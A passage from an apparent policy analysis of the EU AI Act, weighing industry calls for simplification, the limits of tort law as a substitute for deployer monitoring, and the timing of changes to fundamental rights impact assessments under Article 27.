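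A company that runs both the model and the platform could do this now, and Commission guidance could encourage it. The extra work would be modest, because both assessments need much of the same information. Coordination is harder for authorities, which need the company's agreement to use information from one regime to enforce the other. A company with something to hide has little reason to agree, and removing this requirement would probably take new legislation. The AI Office can still read the DSA reports that platforms publish.

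### The case for simplification

All these proposals add work, and many companies want less of it. Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies broadly supported the Act's aims but complained of overlapping rules and high costs. A representative of an industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected deployers' duties to require an "insane administrative effort".

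That fear seems exaggerated, since most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems and few of the 4,000 applications are likely to be high-risk. The researchers chose a small sample for variety rather than representativeness, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. But the interviews show that uncertainty about the rules can itself discourage companies from using AI.

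The study's legal argument deserves more weight. Hacker and colleagues point out that people who carelessly cause harm are already liable under national tort law, whether or not the system is high-risk. A deployer must therefore monitor a dangerous tool and stop using it if necessary, even without Article 26 of the AI Act. They would delete the monitoring duties that repeat this but keep the duty to warn the provider and the authorities. They also fear that the FRIA will become a questionnaire that costs money and protects few people.

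Tort law works best when a victim can see the harm. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2013 German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory search suggestions, which the person defamed could read on the screen. A rejected job applicant can't see how a hiring tool treats her group, so she has little reason to sue. Tort law therefore works well against false statements about individuals but is a poor substitute for testing a hiring tool.

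The warning that fundamental rights impact assessments could become box-ticking is harder to dismiss, because nobody yet knows whether they will improve decisions. That warning is a reason to keep the assessments short and ask for measured error rates.

If supporters of a wider FRIA proposed adding large employers to Article 27, they would also give opponents another chance to delete the article. EDRi and its co-signatories report that industry pressed to remove FRIAs during the Omnibus negotiations, and they warn that each reopening of the Act invites further attempts. It therefore makes sense to begin with the Code, guidance and national rules for public bodies, and to leave Article 27 until authorities have read some completed FRIAs. The first will be due in December 2027, about 20 months before the Commission must report on the whole Act.
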